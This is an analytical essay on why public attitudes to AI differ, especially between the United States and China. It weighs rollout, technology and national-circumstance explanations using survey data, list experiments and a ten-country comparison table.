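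That last remark contradicts the rollout view, since a better rollout mostly means better rewards. The remark is also too strong, because Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% of Americans would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, although only 13% would let it help a lot.

Patel's main evidence is the smart home. Apple, Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade promoting automated lights and thermostats to ordinary people, and he says most still don't care. This is good evidence that people don't long for automation, but it doesn't explain why they would hate it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, found that about half never use chatbots. Of those, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy or accuracy. People with no interest in robot vacuum cleaners are rarely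 hostile to them. Indifference probably turns into anger mostly when people can't avoid a product, which depends on how it is rolled out.

Patel also mentions surveillance, the growing power of technology companies and executives' predictions about jobs, so he doesn't attribute the opposition to the technology alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei attributes the public's hostility almost entirely to distrust. In an August 2026 statement that Willison reproduces, he calls the hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes that go back decades. He also denies that the main cause is AI executives' warnings, which Krugman gave as his first reason. Amodei has an obvious interest in denying this, but he accepts that AI companies have not yet delivered on their promises.

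### Opposition that does not depend on consequences

Some people oppose AI on moral grounds and would not change their minds even if it turned out well. The psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues looked for such people in four studies, reported in the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*.

Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes a study that began with 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, drawn from a large collection of American texts. According to the summary, the headlines used moral language about AI at least as much as about vaccines and genetically modified food. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines show how journalists write, though, and journalists have their own reasons to dislike software that produces text.

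The surveys are more important. The team asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and companionship. The share who opposed AI outright ranged from 6% to 44%. Most of these opponents gave answers that researchers treat as signs of a moral conviction:

- **Consequence insensitivity:** they would object however large the benefits and however small the risks.
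- **Quantity insensitivity:** they think a little of it is as wrong as a lot.
- **Universalism:** they think it is wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

Such answers would be evidence against the rollout view, because a fairer rollout works by changing AI's consequences, such as by protecting jobs, sharing profits or lowering electricity bills. Suppose Ruth, the claims handler in Ohio, believes that only a human should decide whether a widow gets her insurance money. Even if her employer guaranteed her job and gave her half the savings, she would still think the system was wrong.

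Better terms cannot win over people who would oppose a use of AI whatever the consequences. If 40 out of 100 people oppose a use and 24 of them would do so whatever the consequences, better terms could win over at most 16. The working paper's abstract gives no percentage for this group, only "most" opponents, so the real limit is uncertain. If that majority also holds for the use that 44% opposed, better terms could reduce outright opposition to it by less than 22 percentage points.

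The same figures limit how much of the public's distrust this view can explain. Moral objectors cannot exceed 6% of the public for the use that only 6% opposed, or 44% for the use that drew the most opposition. Edelman's poll found that 68% of Americans do not trust AI, so many of them must have some other reason. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, writes in his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that the moralizers are a minority, even if they are loud.

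The objectors seem to act on their convictions. The team contacted earlier participants again 75 and 573 days after the surveys and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization, roughly the distance between an average person and someone in the top sixth, used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people who refused the AI gave up a benefit. But a person who avoids AI because she thinks it was built unfairly would behave the same way.

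The main weakness of using this research against the rollout view is that its questions separate moral objections from practical ones, and a moral objection can be to the rollout rather than the technology. In the 1790s, many people in Britain refused to buy sugar that enslaved people had grown. No discount would have changed their minds, but they had nothing against sugar itself. Similarly, an illustrator who believes that AI companies stole her drawings may say that no benefit could justify AI art, yet accept a model whose makers had asked permission and paid.

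The paper argues that the practical reasons objectors give are mostly rationalizations. It reports that moralizers usually justified themselves in practical language, and that a single underlying factor explained attitudes to all the uses. Someone who objects more than average to AI art, for example, is also likely to object more than average to AI lawyers. The paper interprets this as a sign of one general moral feeling about AI, but a general distrust of the companies that make all these systems could produce the same pattern.

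Other researchers emphasize how much opinion varies between uses. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI and found that moral acceptability differed predictably between them. This is compatible with a single factor, a general attitude toward AI. Suppose Ruth rates AI weather forecasts eight out of ten and AI matchmaking three, while her neighbor rates them six and one. What the AI does explains why both women rate matchmaking lower, but it can't explain why the neighbor is more hostile to both uses, since she and Ruth were judging the same things.

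An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses it covered (art, companionship and legal work). The exception seems to have been chatbots, the kind of AI people know best. Opposition may become less absolute as people get used to a product, or the people who still oppose it may have more practical complaints.

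### Whether people learn the dislike from products

A defender of the rollout view can reply that people encounter AI only through particular products, such as a chatbot with a subscription price, a search summary they can't turn off or a scheduling system their manager chose. Asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% of Americans mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who seem to dislike the technology may therefore be generalizing from their dislike of particular products.

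Research on public attitudes gives this reply some support. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and argue that people form their views of AI partly by encountering particular applications, and that trust in a medical AI system may come from trust in the health service that uses it as well as from the system's accuracy. Patel's claim that better marketing won't work because "you can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences" also supports the reply.

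But most people who use chatbots don't say chatbots have hurt them. In the February 2026 survey, 21% of Americans said chatbots helped their creativity and 11% said they hurt it, according to the Pew chart *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026). For relationships, 6% said chatbots helped, 7% said they hurt, and 35% saw no effect either way. These shares are low partly because about half of adults don't use chatbots. Among those who gave an answer about creativity, about 43% said chatbots helped and 22% said they hurt.

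These users are much more positive about themselves than the public is about people in general. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the figures don't show anyone changing their mind. But they suggest that few people fear for human creativity because a chatbot has damaged their own. People with this fear may be worried about children, or about what they see others doing with AI. Adults under 30 are a partial exception, as they are equally likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity and that they help it, according to another Pew Research Center chart (2026).

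Many Americans were concerned about AI before most people had used a chatbot. Kennedy and colleagues report that when Pew asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, 37% of Americans were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. Yam thinks films such as *The Terminator* prepared people to fear AI in a way no film prepared them to fear smartphones. But people in 2021 had already encountered recommendation algorithms and automated phone lines, so films alone can't explain the 37%.

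Concern then jumped to 52% in 2023, as products like ChatGPT spread, which fits the idea that the products made people concerned. But it was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, even though the share of adults who had used ChatGPT doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to Yam. If using the products made people hostile, concern should have kept rising, unless good experiences offset the bad ones. News about AI may have raised concern more than using it did.

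The two explanations can be hard to separate even in one person. Willison recounts that the software developer Chad Whitacre spent three days working with Anthropic's coding tool for more than twelve hours a day, found it intoxicating, and later left the industry. Whitacre wrote that it was as if he had another "person" in his head, but the person was "a computer system owned by a budding megacorp". His dislike came from using a product, and he was disturbed by how well it worked. He also minded who owned it, an objection that public ownership might have removed without changing the sense of another person in his head.

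Researchers could do more to separate opposition to AI itself from opposition to how it is sold and deployed. They could give randomly chosen people the same chatbot for a year, telling some that it comes from a public library that keeps no data and others that it comes from a company that sells subscriptions. If the library group ended up much friendlier to AI in general, that would show that the terms on which AI is offered affect people's opinion of it. If both groups became equally worried about their children's writing, that would support the view that people oppose the technology itself. A simpler method would be to ask people with moral objections whether they would still object if every artist had consented, no worker had lost income and a public body owned the system. Those who said yes would be the clearest opponents of AI itself, though some might say yes because they don't believe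 such terms are possible.

Comparisons with China are harder to reconcile with the technology view. A chatbot writes a child's essay equally well in Chengdu and in Cleveland, so people in both cities have the same reason to worry about lost skills. Most respondents in China told Gillespie and colleagues that they were concerned about possible harms, so supporters of the technology view can say that Chinese people share many of the objections but expect larger benefits. They then have to explain why people expect such different benefits by pointing to something other than the software, which is similar in both places.

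## The view that attitudes reflect national experience and controls on speech

The software itself can't explain why people in China expect more from it. Supporters of the national-circumstances view attribute this to what each population lived through before it had much AI to judge. Some add that people in China can't always say what they think.

Their best evidence is that Chinese and American attitudes already differed in 2018. That year the marketing firm Dentsu Aegis Network polled 20,000 people in ten countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *China tops global poll for faith in AI technology creating jobs*. In China, 65% expected AI and robotics to create jobs over the next five to ten years rather than take them, compared with an average of 29%. *Why Americans fear the AI future*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2023), gives the American figure as 23%. ChatGPT, the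 AI+ plan and Dario Amodei's prediction about white-collar jobs all came later, so they cannot have caused this 42-point gap. Earlier products may have contributed, since people in both countries already used apps built on simpler AI.

### Growth, schooling and job prospects

The simplest explanation for Chinese optimism about AI is that new technology arrived in China together with rising incomes. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* describes middle-aged technology entrepreneurs who remember hunger, ate meat once a year as children and earned $10 a month as graduates. Zilan Qian points out in Asterisk that China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and 50,000 kilometers of it in 2025. People who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. Wang Hanyang, who has worked in Chinese technology for a decade, told ChinaTalk that people "truly believe"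 technology is good. He spoke over broadband from a remote town in Yunnan that had got its highway only a few years earlier.

Smith gives the opposite account of the United States. Americans spent much of the last four decades watching technology fail to produce the fast, widely shared income growth of earlier periods, and they came to expect that any new technology would just create more winners and more losers. Like the rollout view, this explanation is about who gains, but in this account Americans learned their pessimism from earlier technologies, so fair terms for AI might not reassure them for years. They would discount a promise of shared gains, as the residents in Indiana may have discounted the promise of 300 jobs.

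Chinese schools also teach that falling behind is dangerous. According to Qian, every student learns how the late Qing government closed the country, missed the industrial revolution and lost to European and Japanese forces. Pupils learn a saying adapted from Stalin, that those who fall behind get beaten. openDemocracy's essay argues that this history makes slowing AI down feel like a risk to the nation.

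The same history may explain reactions to Seedance, a Chinese video generator. The Star reports that after a Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread online, Hollywood writers and filmmakers said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete, while many people in China reacted with pride. The director Jia Zhangke made a short film with Seedance and wrote that he wasn't worried about technology replacing movies. National pride can explain why people think China needs AI better than it explains why they expect to gain from it themselves. Only 26% of Edelman's Chinese respondents thought people like them would miss out.

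In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (2026), Wei Wei, a former correspondent for China's state television, thinks the difference starts with job prospects. Wei cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which the share worried about AI displacing jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.4%. In an American poll of people aged 18 to 29, 59% said AI threatened their job prospects.

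The two polls asked different questions, and the prospects of young people in China are not obviously good. Qian puts youth unemployment at close to 17%. According to openDemocracy's essay, China's job market is doing worse than America's, and PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that people are spending less partly because they fear losing their jobs. When S&P Global (2026) asked internet users in both countries the same question, about half in each agreed that AI might replace their jobs. It found that the fear was less intense among young adults in China than in India, but this only weakly supports Wei's comparison with the United States. If job prospects matter, it is probably because older Chinese people have seen living standards rise all their lives. That effect may be fading, since ChinaTalk reports that young people now struggle to live better than their parents.

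A simpler explanation may be China's mix of jobs. ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% of Americans. Today's AI mostly threatens desk work, so a smaller share of Chinese workers has an immediate reason to fear it. But online polls tend to reach educated city dwellers who work at desks, so the job mix explains the poll results less well than the attitudes of the whole population.

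### Layoffs in the 1990s and the "last bus"

Qian starts from a harsher memory of the same decades. By 1997 market competition was ruining many state enterprises, and the government decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The northeast suffered most. In Tiexi, a Shenyang district that was once a center of Chinese heavy industry, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

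Laid-off workers lost both their wages and the support of their *danwei*, or work unit, which had provided housing, medical care, a pension and child care, and had even arranged dates for single employees. The government set up re-employment centers and offered tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers, but the money was often too little or never arrived. One local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 people.

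Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in ten years. Qian argues that as some people got rich and others lost everything, people came to attribute the difference to individual effort. Villagers in Liaoning, a northeastern province, told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbors who hadn't managed to find well-paid work abroad. Officials encouraged this way of thinking by describing the reforms as inevitable and telling people to seize the opportunities.

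Xiang calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to seize the current opportunity because they believe that whoever misses it will miss everything. Around 2000 the opportunity was English, and tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to scream English phrases. In the 2010s it was computer science. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for elementary courses on AI. In 2026 thousands lined up outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their devices, despite repeated government warnings that it was insecure.

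Pollsters can't easily distinguish people who accept AI out of fear from people who want it. Qian cites figures showing that 95% of people in China are willing to accept AI and 49% believe it will replace jobs. She thinks these figures are consistent if people accept AI to cope with the threat. Workers in the 1990s could not stop China's economic reforms, so they could only change themselves.

Qian's account offers a way around the problem that China's thin safety net poses for Ted Chiang's argument. It implies that many Chinese workers are frightened, and that frightened people rush to adopt a technology they see no way of stopping. But layoffs alone can't produce this reaction. A Chinese scholar whom Qian quotes compared Tiexi's decline to that of the American Midwest, and Americans who remember the Midwest's factory closures are not lining up for AI agents. Qian attributes the difference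 to Americans' belief that they can still steer or stop the change. Such a belief depends more on a country's courts, elections and property rights than on how companies sell AI.

The argument is hard to test because both eager and anxious behavior fit it. Comparing Liaoning with the booming south would help little, since Qian says the mentality has since spread across regions and classes, and almost any result could fit that account. She also accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, particularly among people who did well out of the 1990s. A better test would be to ask people whether they would give up AI if all their colleagues and competitors did too. People who are only afraid of being left behind should say yes.

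### What people mean when they say they trust AI

Qian blames the poll questions for part of the confusion. A person who says she trusts AI may mean that it works, that its answers are true or that it offers opportunities she can't risk missing. Suppose a claims handler in Chengdu uses AI every day because her colleagues do, finds it accurate and worries constantly about her job. She could truthfully say that she trusts AI, accepts it and thinks it does more good than harm. She might also wish that nobody had invented it, but her answers to those questions wouldn't show this.

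Researchers at Peking University have studied what trust in AI consists of. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, gave 14 statements to 934 people in December 2025 and looked for groups of statements that the same people tended to agree with. They kept ten statements, which measure three kinds of trust:

- **Instrumental trust:** AI is capable, performs consistently and meets my needs.
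- **Relational trust:** AI shows care and can communicate with people appropriately.
- **Transparency-grounded trust:** I would trust AI more if it explained itself or gave its sources.

A model with three separate kinds of trust fitted the answers much better than a model with one, so a single rating like Edelman's combines judgments that can differ within one person. Scores on the third kind also depend heavily on wording. Someone who distrusts AI today can strongly agree that sources would make her trust it more, and her agreement will count as trust. In an analysis of all three kinds together, people who scored higher on the third used AI less often.

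The team also interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school. One of them distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. That is a complaint about companies, but a pollster would have recorded it as distrust of the technology. Lai and colleagues designed their survey to measure kinds of trust, not to estimate how common trust is in China, so it can't confirm or correct Edelman's 87%.

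### Who answers surveys in China

In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, the political scientist Rory Truex (2025) explains that researchers in China increasingly rely on online panels, whose members volunteer and are usually paid. These panels lean toward young, urban and educated people, and often toward Communist Party members. Some respondents rush through the questions, and some are bots. Widespread internet use makes the panels only slightly more representative, because few people join them. The Peking University team recruited through a service run by the technology company Tencent. Its respondents had an average age of 29, and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree.

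A large face-to-face survey in China provides a check on the Melbourne survey, which took place around the same time. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) used data from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution whose interviewers visited randomly selected households in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. The survey obtained 10,294 valid responses, and most questions used a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average was 4.97 for AI's benefits, 4.50 for its risks and 4.58 for willingness to accept eleven uses of it. Among those uses, household robots scored highest, at 5.66, while virtual companions scored 3.96, just below neutral.

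These answers are mildly favorable. They don't contradict Edelman, because an average can't be converted into a percentage who trust AI, but they suggest a less enthusiastic public than the 87% figure does. The overall averages also cover only 6,617 respondents, because they leave out the more than a third who answered "do not know" to at least one key question. Online panels probably contain few such people.

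Ding and colleagues also found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it, even after adjusting for how much they knew about it. They call this "vigilant trust", meaning that people are open to AI while watching for its dangers. Qian would expect the same result from people who adopt AI because it threatens them. The correlation was only 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in acceptance, which is weak support for either explanation.

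### Censorship and hidden opinions

In a Lawfare article, Yaqiu Wang attributes the lack of resistance to AI in China to state control and warns against taking Chinese acceptance of the technology at face value. She reports that censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools and articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticized a planned national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The government has also dismantled most of the independent groups that could turn private worries about AI into campaigns, as labor groups and digital rights organizations do in the United States.

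Censorship can raise support for AI in polls even if everyone answers honestly, because people may never hear the arguments against it. An experiment on China's social credit system, a government scheme that rewards and punishes people according to how trustworthy officials judge them to be, shows how this can work. Almost 80% of citizens support the system in ordinary surveys, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Kostka and two colleagues told some of 750 Chinese college students about the system's potential for repression, and support fell significantly among those students (Kostka 2022, *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*). If the students had been feigning support out of fear, a reminder of repression should have made them feign more of it.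 Some people in China may similarly like AI in part because they have read little about how the state uses it for surveillance.

Survey answers may also reflect preference falsification, in which people hide their real opinion because it seems risky or unwelcome. Truex quotes the scholar Yasheng Huang's warning that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer. The government promotes AI so openly that this answer is easy to guess. But guessing the standard answer can't explain why so many Chinese respondents told Edelman that generative AI was being forced on them, since officials would not want that answer.

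Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide their views. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70% agree with the sensitive statement. If 92% agree when asked directly, the direct answers overstate trust by about 22 points.

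The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements or none, because the number then reveals her answer to the sensitive one. Researchers choose the harmless statements to make this rare. The method is also imprecise. With 500 people in each group, chance can easily move the estimate by ten points in either direction.

Most list experiments in China have measured support for the government. In one that Truex describes, about 95% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the list experiment estimated his support at between 65% and 70%. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, also found that people overstate their trust in the central government, though a majority still trusts it. *Support for government in China*, by the anthropologist Jason Hickel, includes three other estimates of trust in the national government or its leaders. Two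 are 62% and 66%, and the third comes from an earlier study, which found that people overstated their trust by only four points.

None of these experiments covered AI, but their results allow a rough estimate. Suppose Chinese respondents overstate their liking for AI by 25 to 30 points, as they overstated their support for Xi in the experiment Truex describes, and Americans answer honestly. That would account for about half of Edelman's 55-point gap in trust, leaving 25 to 30 points, and most of the Melbourne survey's 34-point gap on benefits and risks, leaving 4 to 9.

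People in China probably hide their views on AI less than their views on Xi Jinping, because criticizing a chatbot is safer than criticizing the country's leader. Truex estimates that about 10% of people in China are uncomfortable giving their opinion of the regime in a survey. He and Xiaoxiao Shen measured this in *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) by checking how much more often people skip questions about the regime than harmless political questions. People born in the late 1980s and early 1990s skip sensitive questions about as often as people in Western democracies do, and online panels contain many people around that age. The paper also cites experiments in which respondents didn't give more politically correct answers when told that a survey had links to the Communist Party.

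Social media posts show what people say without being asked by a pollster. Lai and colleagues collected 595,403 posts about generative AI from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, dated between January 2023 and September 2024. They used software to pick out about 152,000 that dealt with AI's effects on society and to classify their topic and tone. Posts about work and productivity were the most common and mostly neutral. Negative posts made up 83% of those about misinformation and deepfakes, 64% of those about privacy, and 62% of those about long-term and existential risks. The future of humans and AI had the largest share of positive posts, at only 34%.

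Weibo users evidently criticize AI in public, and the sample includes only posts that censors left up. The percentages can't be treated as poll results, though, because "deepfake" was one of the search terms, and people everywhere post about deepfakes mainly to complain about them.

### A comparison with Germany

A small study of Germans and Chinese people suggests that opinions of AI depend on more than its perceived risks and benefits. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as diagnosing illnesses or knowing a person's secrets. They asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany to each rate 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, on scales from −100 to +100.

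| Average rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| Benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Overall value | 19.7 | −11.9 |

The team then estimated how overall value depends on risk and benefit in each group:

- China: value = 10.3 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit
- Germany: value = −10.3 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

With the average ratings entered, these equations give about 19 for China and −11 for Germany, a difference of roughly 30 points. About 21 of those points, or two-thirds, come from the starting values of 10.3 and −10.3. Even when participants rated something as neither risky nor safe and neither useful nor useless, those from China tended to view it favorably and those from Germany unfavorably.

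The national-circumstances view would predict this, and Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may be the missing factor. But they didn't measure it, and a habit of giving positive ratings would produce the same starting value. The participants were friends, colleagues and relatives of the researchers, plus people those contacts recruited, and each statement received only about a dozen ratings per country. On a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, the same two groups had almost identical positive scores, 4.34 and 4.32, so the difference between them depends on how the researchers asked.

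### Why some of the warmth is probably real

Defenders of the Chinese polls cite widespread use of AI. According to openDemocracy's essay, more than 600 million people in China now use generative AI, about 142% more than a year earlier. Use alone doesn't answer Qian's argument, because people who fear being left behind would use AI too.

Open complaints are better evidence. The journalist Zen Soo reported that in a 2018 survey of 8,000 people by China's state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm, 76.3% said some forms of AI threatened their privacy and about a third said AI threatened their jobs. ChinaTalk describes a later Tencent survey in which nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, as well as viral jokes about replacement and a program called colleague.skill, which is supposed to "distill" coworkers so that they remain useful after AI replaces them.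 In March 2026, well-known voice actors publicly protested that companies were copying their voices without permission.

People in China tell pollsters, sometimes from state bodies, that AI carries risks, and still say they expect to benefit from it. Their optimism is more believable as a result, because people who were only giving the most flattering answer would deny the risks too. But Wang notes that the authorities tolerate complaints about jobs and scams, especially when people present them as concerns about responsible governance, so someone who is frank about her job may still keep quiet about facial recognition. Polls about chatbots and medical apps are therefore more credible than polls about the state's use of AI. People in China probably do expect more from AI than Americans do, but the gap is probably smaller than Edelman's figures suggest.

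### What each view predicts

The three views can be compared using evidence from outside China, where people are less likely to hide their opinions. One useful test is whether people care about an AI developer's nationality. National pride and rivalry should affect attitudes strongly if the national-circumstances view is right, and much less if either of the other two is. In interviews for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, 17 of 20 people in Shanghai strongly preferred Chinese-made AI tools, but the sample is too small to separate the effects of pride and convenience.

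Some results would fit more than one view. For example, if a job guarantee raised support by a few points in every country, supporters of the rollout view and of the national-circumstances view could both cite that as evidence.

| Evidence | Rollout view | Technology view | National-circumstances view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | Hostility is highest where companies deploy AI for profit and workers have little protection | Hostility to the same use of AI is similar everywhere | Hostility follows income, recent growth and trust in government, whatever the rollout model |
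| Stated reasons | Jobs, costs, profits and having no choice | Errors, deception, lost skills and loss of human contact | Similar worries in most countries, but different expected benefits and different freedom to complain |
| Changes in who gains | Support rises a lot when workers keep their jobs or share the savings | Support hardly changes | Support rises a little, and the gap between countries remains |
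| Foreign developers | Nationality matters little if the terms are the same | Nationality matters little if the AI does the same things | People prefer their own country's AI, especially over a rival's |

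## Whether hostility follows the commercial model from country to country

American companies such as OpenAI and Google sell much the same AI products in Italy, South Korea, Australia and India as in the United States. If Americans are hostile to AI because of how these companies sell and deploy it, people in other countries should be hostile too, at least where governments do little to change the terms.

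### The concern question in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) provides the best data for this test. Between January and April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, by phone or face to face everywhere except Australia. It asked whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited, a question it has asked Americans since 2021. The American answers come from Kennedy and colleagues' June survey. The national samples were representative, unlike those of many online polls, but the survey did not include China.

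Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). It was lowest in South Korea (16%), India (19%) and Israel (21%).

India's figure is low partly because many people gave no answer. Only 74% of Indians chose one of the three options, compared with 98% of Americans and 99% of South Koreans. Among Indians who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, still only half the American share.

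American companies supply most of the chatbots that people use in both Italy and South Korea, so the supplier can't explain the 34-point difference between them. This counts against a simple version of the rollout view, in which American products make people hostile wherever they are sold. It also counts against a simple version of the technology view, since the chatbots do the same things in both countries.

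### Ten countries compared

A fair test of the rollout view has to consider how AI is regulated as well as who supplies it. The figures for concern and trust in the table below come from Poushter and colleagues. "Trust" is the share of people with at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively. The laws are those of spring 2025, when Pew conducted its interviews. The European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates risky ones, was by far the strictest of them.

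| Country | More concerned than excited | Main suppliers | General AI law | Income | Trust | View the row fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | American | None at federal level | High | 44% | Rollout, national circumstances |
| Italy | 50% | American | Strict (EU) | High | 37% | National circumstances |
| Australia | 49% | American | None | High | 65% | Rollout |
| Brazil | 48% | American | None, bill pending | Middle | 36% | Rollout, national circumstances |
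| Greece | 47% | American | Strict (EU) | High | 22% | National circumstances |
| France | 35% | American, some French | Strict (EU) | High | 47% | Technology |
| Germany | 29% | American | Strict (EU) | High | 70% | Rollout, national circumstances |
| Japan | 28% | American | None | High | 41% | None |
| India | 19% | American | None | Middle | 89% | National circumstances |
| South Korea | 16% | American, some Korean | Passed, not yet in force | High | 55% | None |

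The last column shows which views each row fits. A row fits the technology view if concern is within three points of the 34% median, because that view predicts similar hostility everywhere and sampling error alone could produce a difference of about three points. Outside that range, a row fits the rollout view if concern is high and the country has no strict law, or if concern is low and it has one. A row fits the national-circumstances view if concern is high and trust is below the 55% median for trust, or if concern is low and trust is above that median.

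By these rules, six rows fit the national-circumstances view, four fit the rollout view and one fits the technology view. Three of those rows fit two views, so they can't help decide between them. Of the rows that separate the rollout view from the national-circumstances view, Australia supports the rollout view, and Italy, Greece and India support the national-circumstances view.

The choice of ten countries also affects the count, because it leaves out many from the middle of Pew's ranking. Under the same rules, ten of all 25 countries fit the national-circumstances view, eight fit the technology view, seven fit the rollout view and four fit none of them. The technology view does better on this count, but it can't explain why concern is three times as high in Italy as in South Korea.

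Income would be a worse measure of national circumstances than trust. If the national-circumstances view predicted high concern in rich countries and low concern in poorer ones, it would fit five of the ten rows instead of six. Germany, Japan and South Korea are rich but relatively unconcerned, and Brazil is poorer but very concerned.

### Whether stricter rules and safety nets reduce concern

Italy is the hardest country to explain if people oppose the way AI is sold and deployed rather than the technology itself. Italians are just as concerned about AI as Americans are, even though Italian workers would be much better protected if their employers adopted the same AI system. Italian employers need a legal reason to dismiss someone, Italians have public health care, and the EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in Italy.

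Concern was only slightly lower where the law was strict. The median share of people concerned was 35% in the nine EU countries in Pew's survey and 39% in the seven rich countries outside the EU. A defender of the rollout view can fairly reply that the AI Act had hardly begun. Its first bans applied from February 2025, when Pew was already interviewing, and most of its obligations had not yet taken effect. Few Italians can have noticed any difference in the products they used. The comparison is therefore a better test of whether having a law reassures people than of whether a working law does.

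Among the seven rich countries outside the EU, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 47% in the four English-speaking countries (the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom) and 21% in Japan, Israel and South Korea. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* also notes that other English-speaking countries closely follow the United States.

This is the best evidence for the rollout view in Pew's data. Political economists often classify these four English-speaking countries as liberal market economies, where companies are relatively free to hire, fire and restructure. Of the 25 countries, only Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom fit the rollout view but not the national-circumstances view. A June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First had similar results. According to GZERO Media (2026), people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic,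 and the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse.

But English-speaking countries also share news, films and social media. An Australian can read Dario Amodei's prediction about white-collar jobs on the same day as an American, even if her employer has no plans to use AI. Her concern may then come from the American debate and have little to do with the terms on which companies deploy AI in Australia. Pew's figures can't separate these two explanations, because the same four countries have both the market economy and the language.

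The results are mixed for Ted Chiang's idea that people with a strong safety net fear technology less. The survey didn't include Denmark, his example, but neighboring Sweden fits his idea well. There, 31% of people were mainly concerned about AI and 22% were mainly excited, and only Israel had a larger excited share. Canada and Australia don't fit, because they have universal health care but concern there was within five points of the American level. South Korea and India have thinner welfare states than Sweden, yet people there were less concerned. A safety net may reduce people's fear of AI, but it is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for low concern.

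### Trust in one's own government

Trust in government explains differences in concern about AI better than strict laws do. In the 25 countries surveyed, Indians are the most likely to trust their own country to regulate AI (89%) and are among the least concerned, while Greeks are the least likely to trust theirs (22%) and are among the most concerned. Across all 25, concern tends to fall as trust rises (a correlation of about −0.5), and differences in trust account for about a quarter of the variation in concern.

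Trust leaves much of the difference in concern between countries unexplained. On average, concern is 3.4 points lower for every 10 points of extra trust. Indians are 45 points more trusting than Americans and 31 points less concerned, so trust would account for about 15 of those 31 points. Even this estimate depends heavily on Greece and India, the two extreme cases. Without them, the correlation shrinks to about −0.35, which could easily arise by chance among 23 countries.

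Australia and Canada are the clearest exceptions. About two-thirds of people in each country trust their government to regulate AI, but they are nearly as concerned about it as Americans are. In Japan, both trust and concern are lower, with 41% trusting the government to regulate AI and only 28% mainly concerned about it.

Comparing people within the same country gives better evidence, because they live under the same laws and mostly use the same products. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their government to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The difference was 35 points in Greece (51% versus 16%) and 26 points in both Australia and South Korea. Pew couldn't make this comparison for Americans because it asked them the two questions in separate surveys.

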